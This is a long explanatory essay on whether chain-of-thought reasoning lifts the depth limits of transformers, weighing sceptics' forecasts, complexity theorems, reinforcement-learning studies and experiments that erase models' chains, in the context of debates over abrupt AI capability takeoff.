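Taylor Lunt, a programmer, accepts that a chain of thought overcomes the depth limit in principle. Lunt illustrates the limit with the Collatz rule, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. Starting from 27, the rule takes 111 steps to reach 1. Lunt argues that because GPT-3 has 96 layers, it could not give this count in one pass unless it had memorised the answer. A model that writes out the numbers can count the steps as it goes.

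Lunt objects more to the models' width. GPT-3's layers have up to 49,152 artificial neurons, which leaves room to memorise many separate patterns instead of forming general ideas. A model might learn the difference between correlation and causation once for psychology and again for software testing, and so lack the shared concept that lets a person apply an idea from one field to the other.

In *Shallow vs. Deep Thinking*, Lunt distinguishes using insights from discovering them. AlphaGo Zero discovered good strategies by playing millions of games against itself. Lunt estimates that this training took 10 to 100 billion times more computation than playing one game with the finished program. Lunt thinks a language model answering a question resembles the finished program, not the training that produced it. In theory the model could write out practice games in its chain of thought and note the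 lessons, but Lunt expects this to take an absurd amount of computation. Lunt guessed, very roughly, that GPT-4.5 would need at least a million times more computing power to do it. If computing power grew by a factor of 2.25 a year, a million-fold increase would take 17 years.

Lunt also assumes that the most valuable problems, such as curing cancer, have no polynomial-time solution. If so, no chain of practical length can solve them in every case, but neither can people, who rely on rules of thumb that work in the cases they meet. The argument therefore depends on how much computation it takes to find a good new rule of thumb. Lunt's figures come from a program that started with no knowledge of Go, whereas a language model has already learned from much of what people have written.

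### What a chain of text leaves out

In *My model of what is going on with LLMs* (February 2025), the theoretical computer scientist Cole Wyeth gave a different reason to doubt chains of thought. A Turing machine only rewrites symbols, so Wyeth accepted that deliberation in symbols must be possible. But a chain of thought works only if the model can turn a rich thought into a few words and continue from those words at the next step. Wyeth thought nobody knew how to make this work and suspected it was impossible.

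Lunt makes a similar point by imagining a person who is allowed to write one word every ten seconds and then forgets everything else. This exaggerates how much a transformer loses between words, because each forward pass can also use vectors computed at earlier positions. Wyeth's essay made the same mistake, and Wyeth added a correction after a reader pointed it out.

Wyeth's main evidence was that language models had "never done anything important". They knew more than any person, yet they had proved no theorem that mathematicians cared about and made no new connection in any science. Wyeth inferred that the models lacked some mental function and that finding it would probably take decades, as earlier advances in neural networks had. One reader mentioned hearing of a chemist who had fixed a failed synthesis with a model's suggestion and could find no trace of the idea online. Another asked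 whether Wyeth would change his mind if a model were the main contributor to a paper in pure mathematics or theoretical physics. Wyeth replied that he would, completely, if the paper were correct and reasonably interesting.

Rafael Harth, writing the same month, argued that models are good at generating thoughts but poor at judging them. Judgement matters most in long arguments, where each step depends on the last. Harth had given successive models a small puzzle about arranging seven cards. In April 2023 GPT-4 guessed an answer at once. After an update that June it wrote out its reasoning but usually got a step wrong. By 2025 reasoning models checked their conclusions and started again when they found a mistake. Harth guessed that these models could manage about four dependent steps and expected that number to grow slowly rather than double on a regular schedule.

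Harth also distinguished following an argument from inventing the concepts that make it short. A modern algebra proof may take five lines because earlier mathematicians spent years finding the right definitions. When a model writes such a proof, those mathematicians have already done most of the work. On this view, a longer chain doesn't by itself make a model better at finding new definitions. Harth's best guess was that human-level AI was more than ten years away, perhaps fifteen. But Harth allowed that long reasoning might turn out to be a single trick, in which case models could go from four reasoning steps to a thousand within two years.

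### An abrupt takeoff from a different kind of AI

People who doubt language models can still expect an abrupt takeoff. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to work like the brain, argued in 2025 that language models will never reach superintelligence and that takeoff will be abrupt because something else will replace them.

Byrnes reasons from the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units and learns almost everything a person knows. Its learning method must be fairly simple, since the instructions for building a brain fit in the genome. People with the same brain design lived on the savannah and later invented farming and rockets. Nobody yet knows how the method works, but Byrnes expects that once researchers find it, a single gaming graphics card will be enough to train and run a human-level AI. The world already has millions of such chips, so AI could go from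 unimpressive to superhuman with very little warning.

Critics disputed both how sudden the change would be and how little hardware it would need. One argued that researchers would first build partial versions of the new method, which would already be useful and would attract investment. Another pointed out that storing the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. A third thought that if language models stalled, the natural conclusion would be that human-level AI was far away, because neuroscientists have looked for the brain's method for decades without finding it.

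If Byrnes is right, the theorems about chain of thought have almost no bearing on takeoff, because they describe transformers and the AI that matters for takeoff would not be a transformer.

### How the predictions had fared by December 2026

Lunt's predictions run to the end of 2027, but events have already overtaken some of them:

| Who | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lunt | No important scientific breakthroughs from AI, except by accident | Wrong |
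| Lunt | Broad agreement that language models have reached a plateau | No such agreement |
| Lunt | Models still reason in text | Mostly true so far |
| Harth | The length of task that models can do will not grow exponentially | Wrong so far for software tasks |
| Wyeth | Sampling long chains of reasoning will not produce real deliberation | Withdrawn |
| Byrnes | Language models will never reach superintelligence | Undecided |

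The clearest evidence comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had cited the year before as a problem that might remain unsolved even after billions of dollars of effort. A forecaster had predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), the forecaster describes revisiting that prediction after AI proved dozens of lesser-known theorems.

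These results refute the claim that language models can't do important work, but they don't fully answer Harth's question about concepts. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end. Mathematicians also dispute the credit for the Navier–Stokes method. Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, which partly supports Lunt's view that discovery takes far more computation than ordinary use. But Lunt wrongly expected that much computation to be out of reach for at least a decade.

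The evaluator METR measures how long a task can be, in the time it takes a skilled human, for models to complete it half the time. In November 2026 it reported lengths of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The tasks mostly involve software and have checkable answers, so the results are weaker evidence about work that is hard to judge.

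Wyeth was the first to concede, writing within a year of the essay that it had underestimated how far reasoning models could go, and that companies seemed able to make transformers more capable by spending money on training. Wyeth later lost a bet with Daniel Kokotajlo about task lengths and came to think it more likely than not that very powerful AI would arrive soon.

Some leading researchers still hold a version of the sceptical view. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, as saying that scaling language models alone will not produce human-level AI. LeCun also argues that errors compound over long outputs. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever says the field has returned to an "age of research". The proofs of 2026 don't contradict this version of the sceptical view, which is weaker than the claim that language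 models can't produce discoveries.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

The formal version of the sceptics' argument is about training and doesn't depend on any forecast. The training method, gradient descent, starts from roughly random weights and repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the model's error. It works when weights slightly closer to the right ones give slightly better answers. If almost every choice of weights does equally badly, nothing guides the search, even if a perfect choice exists.

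Secret parity is the standard example. Someone secretly picks 16 of the 100 positions in a string of zeros and ones. The model is trained on random strings, each labelled with whether the number of ones in the chosen positions is even or odd. There are about 1.3 × 10^18 possible choices, and a model that has found 15 of the positions still does no better than a coin toss, because the missing digit has an even chance of flipping the answer. The obstacle here is gradient descent rather than serial depth, because parity is in TC0 and so some fairly shallow transformer could answer in a single pass.

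Written steps can remove this obstacle. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved this for a one-layer transformer in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024), following an earlier result for recurrent networks by Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua. Kim and Suzuki's training data contains the parities of pairs of the secret digits, then the parities of pairs of those results, and so on. With 16 secret positions, this takes 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 steps. At each step the model only has to find which two earlier values to combine. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 digits, and only the right pair helps predict the next token, which it does perfectly, so each step provides a clear training signal.

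Kim and Suzuki showed that a single weight update is then enough if each step in training builds on correct earlier steps, a practice called teacher forcing. Without any supervision of the steps, gradient descent needs a very large number of updates. In an intermediate case, the model builds on its own earlier steps during training, including any mistakes. It can still learn efficiently if it has extra data for checking whether those steps are consistent.

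Eran Malach generalised the idea in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023). Any efficient computation is a sequence of simple operations. If the training text records every operation, the model only has to learn the simple rule that produces each token from earlier ones. It can then run the whole computation by applying what it has learned repeatedly. Malach proved that this works even for linear predictors, which are far simpler than transformers. In experiments, a network without attention learned to multiply four-digit numbers from examples with the working written out. Malach concluded that much of the power of language models comes from learning to predict text one token at a time, rather than from the transformer's design.

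These theorems support the optimists only where someone can supply the intermediate steps. Textbooks contain worked solutions to millions of problems, but nobody can write one for a problem that is still unsolved.

### The globality barrier

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), Emmanuel Abbe, Samy Bengio and colleagues looked for a general way to tell which tasks a transformer can learn without help. They define a task's globality degree as the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token appears, reveal anything useful about the answer. Secret parity with 16 positions has a degree of 16, since any 15 digits reveal nothing about the answer. The researchers conjecture that transformers can efficiently learn from scratch only tasks whose degree stays constant as the input grows.

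Abbe and colleagues give the example of a network that forms either one ring of 2n points or two rings of n points. The model receives the links in random order and must predict whether two particular points are in the same ring. Any small set of links looks the same in both cases, so the degree grows with n. They proved, for a standard idealised form of gradient descent, that a transformer can't learn this task efficiently. In their experiments, ordinary transformers also failed as the rings grew.

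A chain of thought helps only if training shows the model what to write in it. If each training example follows the links round the ring one at a time, the next token depends on the current point and one link, and the model learns the task. If training checks only the final answer and leaves the model to come up with the working, the barrier remains. Even a model trained on good working may fail on inputs longer than those in training. The format that worked best makes each step depend only on the question and the previous step. On some arithmetic tasks, it let models handle inputs up to six times as long as those they had trained on.

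This doesn't necessarily rule out training reasoning models by rewarding only correct answers, because those models don't start from random weights and their training problems vary in difficulty.

### Learning to reason from correct answers alone

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* shows how much these two differences matter. In its task, each prompt lists the links of two separate chains of n points, followed by a starting point. The model writes one point after another until it writes the end point of either chain. It gets a reward if that end point is on the same chain as the starting point. The reward doesn't depend on the route, so a model that wanders back and forth for a long time before arriving gets the same reward as one that goes straight there.

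The proof assumes that the model is already slightly more likely to follow links forwards than backwards, and that a fixed share c of the training examples start within a fixed distance of the end. It also assumes that there are no examples of medium difficulty, though experiments suggest this condition is unnecessary. Under these assumptions, training for a time proportional to n²/(cε²) makes every step a forward one with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds from any starting point, including ones further from the end than any in training. The model therefore learns the direct method, even though the wandering one would earn the same reward.

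Without easy examples, the model learns almost nothing. If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of n away from the end, training barely changes the model's behaviour for a time that grows exponentially with n.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of staying on course at each step, and once it goes off course it is equally likely to finish at either end. From three steps away, it is right about 61% of the time. From 50 steps away, its chance of being right is only about four parts in a trillion above one half. If training raises the chance of staying on course to 61%, success from three steps away rises by about half a percentage point, which is enough to guide further training. Success from 50 steps away rises by about five parts in a trillion. Because the skill is the same at any distance, what the model learns from short trips also works on long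 ones.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, on systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. They rated each problem's complexity by how much reasoning it takes and tested the model on problems of complexity 15:

| Training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| Only complexity 15 | 52.9% |
| An even mix of 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
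| An even mix of 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained on problems no harder than complexity 10 did far better than the one trained only on problems like those in the test. Training only on very easy problems also failed. A second small model, from Meta's Llama family, gave similar results.

The theorem covers only a one-layer transformer with simplified attention, and the experiments cover only one kind of problem. Still, the result makes the sceptics' argument more precise by suggesting that rewarding correct answers can teach long reasoning when a model starts with some competence and there are easier versions of the hard problems. Mathematics and programming have many easier versions. Harth's example, inventing a useful concept, may not, because it's unclear what an easy, checkable version would be.

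### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The assumption that a model starts with some competence leads to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more often. Yang Yue and colleagues argued for the second answer in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They gave each model up to 1,024 attempts at a problem, rather than one, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

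Giving a model many attempts reveals abilities that it rarely shows. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics questions, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. A smaller original model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

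Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model rely more on methods it already has, with some loss of variety. They found that training a model on chains written by a stronger model extended the range of problems it could solve, which fits Malach's theorem.

Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) that allowing many attempts also rewards lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the correct one. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand. Wen and colleagues used another model to check the reasoning systematically, and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on the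 AIME at every number of attempts they tested.

Other researchers questioned whether the training had been long or varied enough. For *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles. It learned to solve some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. The gains were largest on tasks where the original model was weakest. On some tasks that the original model already did well, the range of problems the trained model could solve stayed the same or shrank, as Yue and colleagues had found.

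In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues invented a set of functions that rearrange strings of letters, so that no model could have seen them before, and taught a model each one separately. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that apply two functions in a row. The model got better at problems that apply three or more, which it had not been trained on. Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't have this effect, and neither did training the model to imitate worked solutions to the two-function problems. The model already knew each function, but it learned how to combine them from the rewards.

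Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a sense the original model can already write any proof. But if it would write a particular proof only once in a trillion attempts, nobody would ever see it, and training that makes the model write that proof routinely has, for practical purposes, added an ability. The 2025 experiments can detect abilities that appear about once in a thousand attempts, but not rarer ones.

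The answer affects how large a gain to expect from longer chains. If Yue and colleagues are right in general, reinforcement learning can only bring out abilities that a model already has from earlier training, and the gains should level off once it has brought them out. The gains could continue for much longer if models learn to combine skills, because each new combination can become a component of the next. The proofs of 2026 make Yue and colleagues' view hard to believe for the strongest models, since it would mean that these models could have found such proofs in a few hundred attempts before reinforcement learning. But those projects also used large teams of agents, computer proof-checking and, in some cases, human guidance, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

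## Whether hard tasks need the chain of thought

The case for an abrupt takeoff assumes that much of general intelligence requires long sequences of dependent steps. If most valuable tasks can be done in a single forward pass, then chain of thought changed little by lifting the depth limit, and it must help in some other way. Researchers have tested the assumption by removing the chain of thought from small transformers on tasks whose structure is well understood, and from large models on mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

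### Small transformers on tasks of known structure

Besides the shuffles, Li and colleagues trained small transformers on three other tasks. One is adding a list of numbers modulo 7, which a constant-depth circuit can do. Another is evaluating a random circuit, which is P-complete. The third is repeated squaring, which means squaring a number many times in a row and keeping only the remainder after division by a prime. As with the shuffles, some models answered directly, some wrote out the intermediate results, and some had to predict those results without reading them back.

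On the circuit and squaring tasks, models with a chain always did better than models without one, and the gap was largest for models with few layers. On modular addition, shallow models could handle lists of moderate length without a chain. But the chain helped there too, especially on long lists, so an improvement from a chain does not prove that a task is serial.

The squaring task is also less serial than it looks. Cryptographers believe repeated squaring has no shortcut when the divisor is the product of two large secret primes. Li and colleagues used known primes below 1,000, which they acknowledge doesn't quite meet the conditions for that assumption. With such small numbers, the remainders soon repeat. If you start from 3 and keep the remainder after dividing each square by 7, you get 2, 4, 2, 4 and so on, so the millionth remainder is 4. A constant-depth circuit could count the squarings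 and look up the answer. The models without a chain didn't learn this shortcut, so their failure reflects the limits of training as well as depth.

### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues ask what a transformer can do without its chain of thought, however the model was trained. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on randomly drawn inputs. They fix in advance the circuit's depth and the power of the input length n that limits its size. Otherwise, for any single input length, a circuit could be big enough to store every answer, and the ceiling would be 100%.

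Tasks can be serial to different degrees. If shallow circuits fail only on rare inputs, a model without a chain of thought can still be right almost every time. On other tasks, shallow circuits fail on a fixed share of inputs, however long the input gets. At the extreme, they do no better than guessing. If TC0 and NC1 differ, one such task is finding the combined result of a sequence of shuffles, each drawn from the 60 even shuffles of five objects.

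A transformer that runs a constant number of times is a shallow circuit, and three theorems follow from this. The necessity theorem is the filler result described earlier, that a model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling once the content of its chain of thought is removed.

The depth theorem shows that no shallow computation can reproduce a successful model's chains, even roughly. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on a task that shallow circuits get right at most 2% of the time, and a shallow program imitates its chains. If the program's chains had nearly the same distribution as the model's, the model would be right nearly as often when it read them. But the program and the model's final pass together form a shallow circuit, so their accuracy is at most 2%. The two distributions must therefore differ by at least 0.88, on a scale where 1 means that they never produce the same chain.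 So no training method can compress the reasoning for such a task into a fixed number of tokens.

The locality theorem concerns the final step, in which the model gives its answer in one pass after the chain ends. A shallow circuit could therefore compute the answer from the question and the finished chain. All the serial work has to happen in the chain, although the chain need not be readable or describe that work accurately.

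To test these predictions, He and colleagues trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on tasks with 60 possible answers. Models that wrote a chain solved lists of every length up to 128. Models without one did as follows:

| Task | Ceiling | Accuracy without a chain on 128 items |
|---|---|---|
| Add numbers modulo 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Multiply even shuffles of four objects while adding numbers modulo 5 | 100% | 25% |
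| Multiply even shuffles of five objects | About 1.7% | About 1.7% |

In models trained with a chain on the five-object task, replacing the chain with filler, random tokens or a template reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models still needed their chains after reinforcement learning. Those trained further on final answers alone got 71% to 80% of 32-item lists right with their chains and were at chance without them.

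The four-object task shows how far a model can fall short of what its architecture can compute. A shallow circuit can solve the task, but training didn't produce one. The models learned the part of the answer that can be worked out by counting and guessed among the four remaining possibilities.

He and colleagues also measured how many five-object shuffles a model can follow in a single pass. Models with two, four and eight layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110 shuffles, however long the list. They were trained to output the correct running product at every position, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain the limit. Each doubling of the layers multiplied the number of shuffles by nearly four. This is better than one shuffle per layer, but worse than the pairing method, for which the number grows exponentially with depth.

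Some models also failed for a reason unrelated to depth. They had to write only every kth running product, and so combine k shuffles in each pass. None did better than chance for any k greater than 1, even though four layers are enough to follow 30 shuffles.

### Erasing the chains of open models

The 60 even shuffles combine in the same way as the 60 rotations of a twenty-sided die, so the task can be put into words. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models, an open-weight family from Alibaba, an object's starting orientation, a series of rotations, and a list of what each rotation does to each orientation. With its full chain, the 32-billion-parameter model named the right final orientation 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. With filler or no chain, no model scored above 3% for any number of rotations.

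The ceiling can't explain why a model with 64 layers fails after four rotations, even though the result looks like the predicted fall to the baseline. Without a chain, the same models failed just as badly on the two tasks whose ceiling is 100%. They had probably never learned to look up several results in a row without writing them down. Even with a chain, no model scored above 7.5% beyond eight rotations.

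The researchers then used MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. They let Qwen3-32B and three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 write their chains of thought, then edited the chains and forced the models to answer immediately. Replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 points on the 2025 AIME.

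Other edits show how the models use a finished chain. Shuffling its sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the model only has to find the sentence that states the answer. Shuffling its tokens was as harmful as deleting the chain, even though the answer was still intact in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. Given only the first half of its chain, Qwen3-32B solved 33% of the 2024 AIME problems, and that half already stated the answer for 38% of the problems. The models were therefore reading off a result that the chain had reached step by step, as one would expect from the locality theorem.

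The tests show that these models rely on their chains, but they don't prove that the mathematics is inherently serial, because nobody knows how high a model could score on either benchmark without a chain. A different model might solve many of the same problems directly. The largest model tested solved 33% of MATH-500 without a chain, compared with 13% for the weakest. Both benchmarks are also fixed sets of short problems, while the theorems are about inputs that grow without limit.

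### Where chains help and where they don't

If chains help by adding serial steps, they should help most on problems with many steps and hardly at all on questions of fact. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested this on three older open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The study compared short direct answers with written reasoning on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Change in accuracy with a chain (percentage points) |
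|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | +54 to +68 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | +55 to +68 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | +2 to +5 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | 0 to +3 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | −29 to +23 |

Changing the names and numbers in the GSM8K problems left the gap at 60 to 65 points, so the models were not just recalling memorised answers. Kurtulush also cites a 2025 analysis in which Sprague and colleagues traced 95% of the gain from chain of thought on MMLU to items with an equals sign in the question or the response.

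The programming results are harder to interpret. Reasoning first helped the largest model but lowered the smallest one's score from 74% to 46%, and Kurtulush has no explanation for this. The direct condition allowed up to 256 tokens, because a program takes that many to write. A program can act as a chain of thought, since the model can build each line on the ones before it. The same is true of a proof or an essay, so only tasks with very short answers test what a model can do in a single pass.

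Within the mathematics benchmarks, Kurtulush sorted problems by a rough count of their steps. For the largest model, accuracy was:

| Steps | MATH, direct | MATH, with a chain | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 88% | 54% | 98% |
| 2–3 | 31% | 88% | 54% | 95% |
| 4–6 | 22% | 85% | 18% | 92% |
| 7 or more | 15% | 83% | 7% | 93% |

Accuracy on direct answers falls as problems require more steps, while accuracy with a chain of thought hardly changes. A shortage of serial steps would produce this pattern, although the bottom row for GSM8K contains only 14 problems. But the model also failed about half of the one-step problems, which 64 layers should handle easily. Kurtulush acknowledges that the chain adds total computation as well as serial steps, and that the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

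### What newer models do in a single pass

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt ran similar tests on commercial models up to late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% to 90% on MATH, the AIME and similar contests without a chain of thought, and did about as well on hard problems as on easy ones, which suggests that it remembered the answers. For *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt therefore collected 907 mostly easy problems from less familiar sources, mainly American middle-school contests and Hungarian high-school ones.

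Opus 4.5 solved 45% of these problems when it answered immediately, 51% when the prompt repeated the problem five times, and 91% when it could reason. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, solved 10% without a chain of thought. With repeats, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that, by the model's own estimate, would take a good high-school competitor three to four minutes, so its single-pass time horizon was a few minutes. METR's time horizons for models that can reason and use tools now run to many hours, but those cover newer models and mostly software tasks.

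In a companion study, Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, used questions that chain facts together. A two-hop question might ask who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year 1900 plus the number of representatives Texas has in the US House. The model has to recall the number before it can recall the winner. The results below, together with those for arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, use whichever repeats or filler helped most:

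| Model | Released | Arithmetic | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 11% | 10% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 55% | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 68% | 60% | 34% |

With four hops, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain, because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning and Greenblatt had to use a workaround.

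Models are clearly getting better at answering in one pass, but not steadily. Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on the multi-hop questions. GPT-5.1, a strong reasoning model, scored 16% on the arithmetic problems when it had to answer immediately, about the same as GPT-4o, released a year and a half earlier. Better single-pass arithmetic therefore can't explain OpenAI's progress on hard problems between those two models. OpenAI's later Astra models are a separate case, because looped layers would give them extra depth within a pass.

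One more dependent step can sharply reduce accuracy. Opus 4.5 was right 86% of the time when asked to add two recalled numbers, such as the age at which someone died and the atomic number of an element. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, it was right 7% of the time. Greenblatt also found that models were better at recalling several facts and adding them up, which they can do in parallel, than at following an equally long chain of facts in which each depends on the one before, though the difference was smaller than he had expected.

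### Why a few hops are hard

A model with around 100 layers should have enough depth for four lookups, so a lack of depth probably doesn't explain why models struggle with multi-hop questions. Filler tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. Filler adds parallel computation but no serial depth, so a lack of depth can't have been the only obstacle on the additional questions the model got right.

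The location of the facts seems to matter. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. This task closely resembles the rotations that Qwen3-32B failed at, so whether a model can do four lookups in one pass depends a lot on the model.

One possible reason is that a model stores each remembered fact in particular layers. Suppose layer 60 produces the number of representatives, but layer 40 holds the list of Nobel winners. Within one pass, the number can't go back to layer 40, so the model can't use it to find the winner. A table in the prompt avoids the problem if the model can consult it from many layers. Writing the number down also avoids it, because the next pass has the number available from the first layer.

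*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers taught models, including GPT-4o, invented facts and then asked questions that combined two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was invented and the other was already familiar. Both kinds of question take two steps, so the number of steps can't explain the difference.

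In ordinary use, too, models often need a chain of thought to combine facts they know. *Omanic* (2026) broke complex questions into single facts and checked each one separately. Even when a model knew every fact, it answered only about 60% of the combined questions correctly without a chain. A chain helped less as the number of unknown facts rose, and didn't help at all when a model got three of them wrong.

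The chain of thought therefore seems to allow computations of unlimited depth in theory, and to help in practice with as few as three or four steps, because models use their layers far less efficiently than the best possible circuit would. Better training could reduce the practical benefit, but it wouldn't change the theoretical one.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

The broadest claim that hard tasks need serial computation is the Serial Scaling Hypothesis of Liu and colleagues, cited earlier in support of step 2 of the argument for an abrupt takeoff. It counts a problem as serial only if the problem is outside NC, the class of problems with fast parallel methods. This definition is stricter than the one used for the shuffles, and under it multiplying shuffles is a parallel task.

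Their arguments reduce each activity to a problem that complexity theorists already believe to be serial:

| Activity | Reason to think it is serial |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Colliding balls can be arranged to carry out any computation, so predicting them can be as hard as running a program |
| Planning | In some specially constructed decision problems, even a nearly optimal strategy requires serial computation |
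| Mathematics | The quantities in a word problem form a network of dependencies, and working out such networks is P-complete in general |

They also cite experiments. On four sets of competition problems, one long chain of thought did better than a majority vote over several short ones that used the same total number of tokens. On a test of graduate-level science, longer chains kept improving accuracy after voting had levelled off. In a simulated walking task, a control network with eight narrow layers did better than one with four layers that were 16 times as wide.

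These experiments support the hypothesis only in part. Majority voting is a weak way to use parallel computation, because the separate attempts can't share partial results. The teams of agents behind the 2026 proofs presumably could share theirs. The walking result may also mean that deeper networks are easier to train for that task, since eight layers is still a very shallow computation.

A more basic weakness of the reductions is that they concern the hardest cases of each problem. GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps, so their resemblance to a P-complete problem is weak evidence that a model with dozens of layers needs a chain to solve them. If each intermediate result is used only once, the problem is an arithmetic expression, which can be evaluated quickly in parallel at any length.

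### Parallel shortcuts and approximate answers

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may cover most cases in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. Both concessions weaken the case for step 2. Billiard balls can act as a computer only if someone arranges them very carefully. An engineer with a container of gas usually wants its pressure, which a formula gives directly, rather than the position of every molecule.

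Go shows how good an approximation can be. AlphaGo Zero's final network played at roughly professional level without search, even though choosing the best move seems to require working through many replies in order. It needed search only to play better than that. Training had compressed the results of millions of games into judgements the network could make in one pass.

Image generators are another example. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in many small, successive steps. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, these steps never take the model beyond TC0 if the network that performs each one is in TC0. These models still produce convincing pictures, and some versions need only one to four steps. Much useful output therefore requires little serial depth. Video generators, however, often break the laws of physics, and Liu and colleagues suggest this may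 be because the models fail to track objects that move out of view.

Approximate answers are more useful for some tasks than others. A slightly inferior move in Go may not change the result of the game, and a picture with a misplaced shadow is still usable. But one false step invalidates a proof, and one wrong line can stop a program from running. Approximate answers are therefore least useful in mathematics and programming, the two areas where developers have put the most effort into training models to write long chains of thought.

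## Whether errors compound over long chains

The theorems about chain of thought assume that the model writes every intermediate result correctly. Real models make mistakes, and one mistake can make every later step wrong. A longer chain therefore adds serial depth but also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If errors compound quickly enough, the extra depth helps very little.

### LeCun's argument

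Yann LeCun has put this worry in its best-known form. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* records his explanation from March 2024. Each token that a model writes has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. If errors are independent and the model never repairs any of them, a chain of n steps stays right with probability

(1 − e)^n,

which shrinks exponentially as the chain grows. According to the trade site PPC Land, LeCun's slides for a September 2025 seminar called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

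| Accuracy per step | Steps until the chance of no error falls to half | Chance of 1,000 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |

The table also supports the best reply to LeCun, which is that small gains in accuracy can greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete. Each row has a tenth of the errors of the row above and allows ten times as many steps, although the gain in accuracy shrinks from 9 percentage points to 0.9 and then to 0.09. In general, a model with accuracy p per step can do ln(s)/ln(p) steps with a success rate of s (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*). Scores on short questions may therefore seem to have stopped improving while the length of task a model can finish is still growing fast. If developers keep halving the error rate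 at regular intervals, that length grows exponentially. A commenter quoted in the forum essay *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* considered only a single halving and took it as bad news that this "merely doubles" the length.

Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the formula is valid algebra. Its weakness is that it assumes the error rate stays the same along the chain, errors are independent, and the model can't undo them. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption".

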